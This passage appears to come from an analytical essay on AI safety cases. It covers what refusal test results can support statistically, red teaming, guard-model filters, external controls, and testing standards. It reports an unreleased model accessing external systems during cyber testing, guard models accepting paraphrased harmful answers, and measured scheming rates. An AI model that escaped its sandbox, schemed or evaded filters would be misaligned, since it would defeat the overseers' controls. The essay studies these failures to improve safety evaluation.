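The 500 refusals don't establish either premise. A model could treat all requests of type T alike, complying with each one in 1 of 200 answers on average, and still have an 8% chance of passing all 500 tests. Other models might refuse most wordings and comply with a few, as happened in the tests by Moshood and colleagues.

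Running more tests makes the second premise more plausible, but the safety case still depends on it. After 500,000 refusals, the developer would still need a reason to think that the remaining requests resemble the tested ones. Bernot and colleagues wanted testers to state such hypotheses next to their results. A reviewer could then ask who wrote the 500 prompts, how they chose them and which wordings they left out.

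### A claim that the tests can support

The developer can also keep the results and change the claim. Suppose the tester drew the 500 prompts independently from real requests of type T and sampled one answer to each. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

The rewritten claim has to state what this figure depends on. Here is an example:

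| Part of the claim | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The model" | The version for release, with the same instructions and settings that users will get |
| Distribution | All requests of type T | Requests of type T in a random sample of last month's English conversations |
| Rate | Never complies | Complies in at most 0.6% of answers |
| Confidence | Not stated | 95% |
| Wordings | Any | Users' own, in the proportions in which they occur, including typing errors |
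| Failure | Not stated | The answer gives usable help, in the judgement of two trained people |
| Expiry | None | After any change to the model, its instructions or its users |

The tester needs a way to find requests of type T among the conversations. If software does this, the claim covers only the requests that the software detects. The software may miss disguised requests, which could be the ones the model is most likely to answer.

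The same 500 passes can support very different limits, depending on how the developer obtained them:

| Source of the 500 passes | Upper limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 500 requests drawn at random | 0.6% |
| The same, with a judge that misses half of all failures | 1.2% |
| 50 requests drawn at random, with nine paraphrases of each | 5.8% |
| 500 prompts that the developer's staff made up | None |

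The third row counts each request only once, so the limit holds no matter how closely the paraphrases agree. In the last row, the developer could get a limit only by assuming the staff's prompts resemble real users' prompts.

The limit also assumes that the developer didn't keep trying until a model passed. Suppose the developer tests ten versions, each with a failure rate of 0.6%, and releases one that passes all 500 tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The developer can avoid this problem by testing the chosen version on a fresh sample and reporting the result whatever it is.

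If users send 10,000 requests of type T a month, the rewritten claim allows about 60 harmful answers. That might be acceptable for rude jokes but not for instructions for making explosives, so the developer should set the acceptable rate before running the tests. Lee and colleagues found that AI safety cases often omit this rate. In many of them, developers argue that their system is no worse than another, without setting a numerical limit or showing that the other system is safe.

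Two models can pass the same number of tests and still have very different failure rates. If an old model and a new one both pass 500 random tests, the old one might fail on 1 in 10,000 answers and the new one on 60 in 10,000.

### Claims about every prompt

For the most serious harms, a developer may want to claim that the model can't help cause them, whatever the prompt. Testing a sample of prompts can't establish this, because a single counterexample among the untested prompts would refute it.

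The template by Lee and colleagues contains an example of this problem. It uses refusals "across tested scenarios" to support the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". Lee and colleagues list this type of argument as deductive, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But the model might comply in an untested scenario, or after someone retrains it to stop refusing. They acknowledge elsewhere that reasoning from test results can't guarantee future behaviour, and that arguments of this type also need tests of behaviour.

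Another of their examples really is deductive. If an AI system has no access to external networks, it can't send sensitive data out over them. This holds for every prompt because it doesn't depend on how the model answers. The developer still has to show that the system has no such access, but engineers can check this by inspecting its connections and permissions.

Some safety cases argue that a model can't cause a certain harm, rather than that it will refuse to. If a model fails at the easier steps of a cyberattack even when testers give it tools and coach it, it probably can't carry out the whole attack, however the request is worded. The developer then doesn't have to assume that the model refuses every wording, but does have to assume that the testers got the best possible performance out of it. Lee and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or additional tools can bring out new capabilities.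 The argument also stops working once a model is capable enough to pass the tests.

### Claims about attackers

The 0.6% limit doesn't apply to someone who keeps rewording a request until the model complies. To support a claim about attackers, testers have to search for failures themselves, a practice called red teaming.

Suppose 30 skilled people each spend a week trying to make the model comply, and all of them fail. If they were a random sample of likely attackers, the zero-failure formula would put an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of attackers who succeed within a week. The number of prompts they sent doesn't matter, because each person counts as one test.

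Even if only 1% of attackers can succeed, at least one in a group of 1,000 almost certainly will, and that person can publish the prompt for everyone else. At the same rate, there is a 74% chance that all 30 testers will fail. The developer can therefore claim that a search of a stated size found no working attack, but not that none exists.

Safeguards that don't depend on the model's answer provide a different kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues give the examples of letting a system run only approved tools and keeping it from controlling industrial equipment directly. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, and engineers can read its code.

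Lee and colleagues also count filters around the model as external controls. But if the filter is itself a neural network, its test results rest on the same hidden premise. Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models that confidently rejected a harmful response often accepted some paraphrase of it.

Adding a filter may also help less than its own test results suggest. Suppose the model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the filter misses 1% of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, one harmful request in 10,000 produces a harmful answer that gets past the filter. If the model's harmful answers are unusual ones that the filter misses half the time, the figure is one in 200. Separate tests of the model and the filter could give the same results in both cases, so the tester has to test them together.

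External controls can fail too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In response, the company tightened network access, permissions and the sandboxes that isolate its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training through rewards) run while it strengthened its safeguards. A claim that a system can't reach the outside world therefore needs separate evidence, including tests in which a capable model tries to get out.

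### Equivalence partitioning in standards for AI

Standards for testing AI give mixed advice about equivalence partitioning. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An annex reviews the techniques in an older standard for safety-related software and comments on whether they suit AI. It lists equivalence classes and input partition testing as "applicable to AI technology elements as well", without a warning. It does warn that testers may find it difficult to cover the input space adequately with other techniques, such as running every statement in the code.

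The main text is more cautious. It warns that many older techniques, including some in existing safety standards, work poorly or not at all on most AI systems that learn from data.

The report also recommends checking the assumption behind partitioning, which is that results stay stable across inputs that people would put in the same group. It suggests several methods, including metamorphic testing, searching for adversarial examples and measuring the safe radius around an input. A developer who read only the annex would miss this advice and might test one input per class.

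ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) is part of the newer 42119 series on testing AI. Its introduction endorses, without qualification, testing AI systems with the techniques from a general software-testing standard, which include equivalence partitioning. Other parts of the series cover red teaming and the assessment of systems that generate text from prompts, so the series doesn't rely on the older techniques alone.

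ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) has separate headings for five ways to test an AI system without looking inside it, including combinatorial and metamorphic testing. Equivalence partitioning isn't among them, though its omission isn't a warning against using it. The guidelines cover adversarial examples, but the Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, complains that they describe such attacks without explaining how to test a system's robustness against them. In a report on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2021) warns more generally that methods for validating other systems don't always carry over to neural networks.

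A developer can therefore follow a recognised standard and still have no evidence that the classes are homogeneous. In a safety case, the developer should report how often results differed within each class, as well as citing the standard.

### Are bounded claims enough for a decision?

Feakins and colleagues think that research on safety cases for frontier AI relies too heavily on testing finished models. They argue that this research treats a system as safe because testers found no bad behaviour, whereas aircraft makers don't call a plane safe merely because it didn't crash during tests. Safety also depends on engineering decisions throughout development. A safety case should therefore identify the possible hazards and document how the developer removed or reduced each one, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

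This kind of evidence could support the hidden premise that a system handles untested inputs like tested ones. If the developer removed texts about explosives from the training data, there is reason to expect the model to be less helpful on the subject however a user phrases the request. Reading a conventional program's code provides similar support.

But Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't completely remove dangerous information from such large collections of text, and that training a model on human feedback is also imperfect. They doubt that mathematical proofs will work for networks this large and general. Developers will still have to test the model to find out how well the precautions worked. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%, as measured in tests.

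Lee and colleagues accept that AI safety cases have to work with incomplete knowledge. They recommend claims with stated limits, supported by several kinds of evidence, such as red teaming, expert judgement and records from actual use. Like Zhao, they want the developer to say which changes require a new assessment. On this view, a decision to release a model requires good reasons to think the remaining risk is acceptable, not proof that no prompt can make the model fail.

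Monitoring can make a limited claim much stronger. If the developer checks 1,000 random requests of type T every month after release and finds no failures in a year, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 0.6% to 0.025%, as long as the model and its use stay the same. If the failure rate rises to 0.6% after an update, a month's sample has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one failure.

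Few safety cases use monitoring this way so far. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring during use. Many also did not report how recent or independent their evidence was, or how much of the system's use it covered.

How far a safety case can rely on test results depends on how much harm a single failure could do and whether the developer can respond in time. For a chatbot that is occasionally rude, a 0.6% limit and regular monitoring may well be enough. If the failure is help with a weapon, monitoring may reveal it only after someone has used the answer, and people who want such help will search for a wording that works. The developer then has to rely mainly on evidence that the model lacks the ability, on external controls, or on restricting who can use the model.

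Feakins and colleagues explain that British safety regulation also requires companies to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. So 500 refusals would not justify a developer leaving out a cheap additional safeguard.
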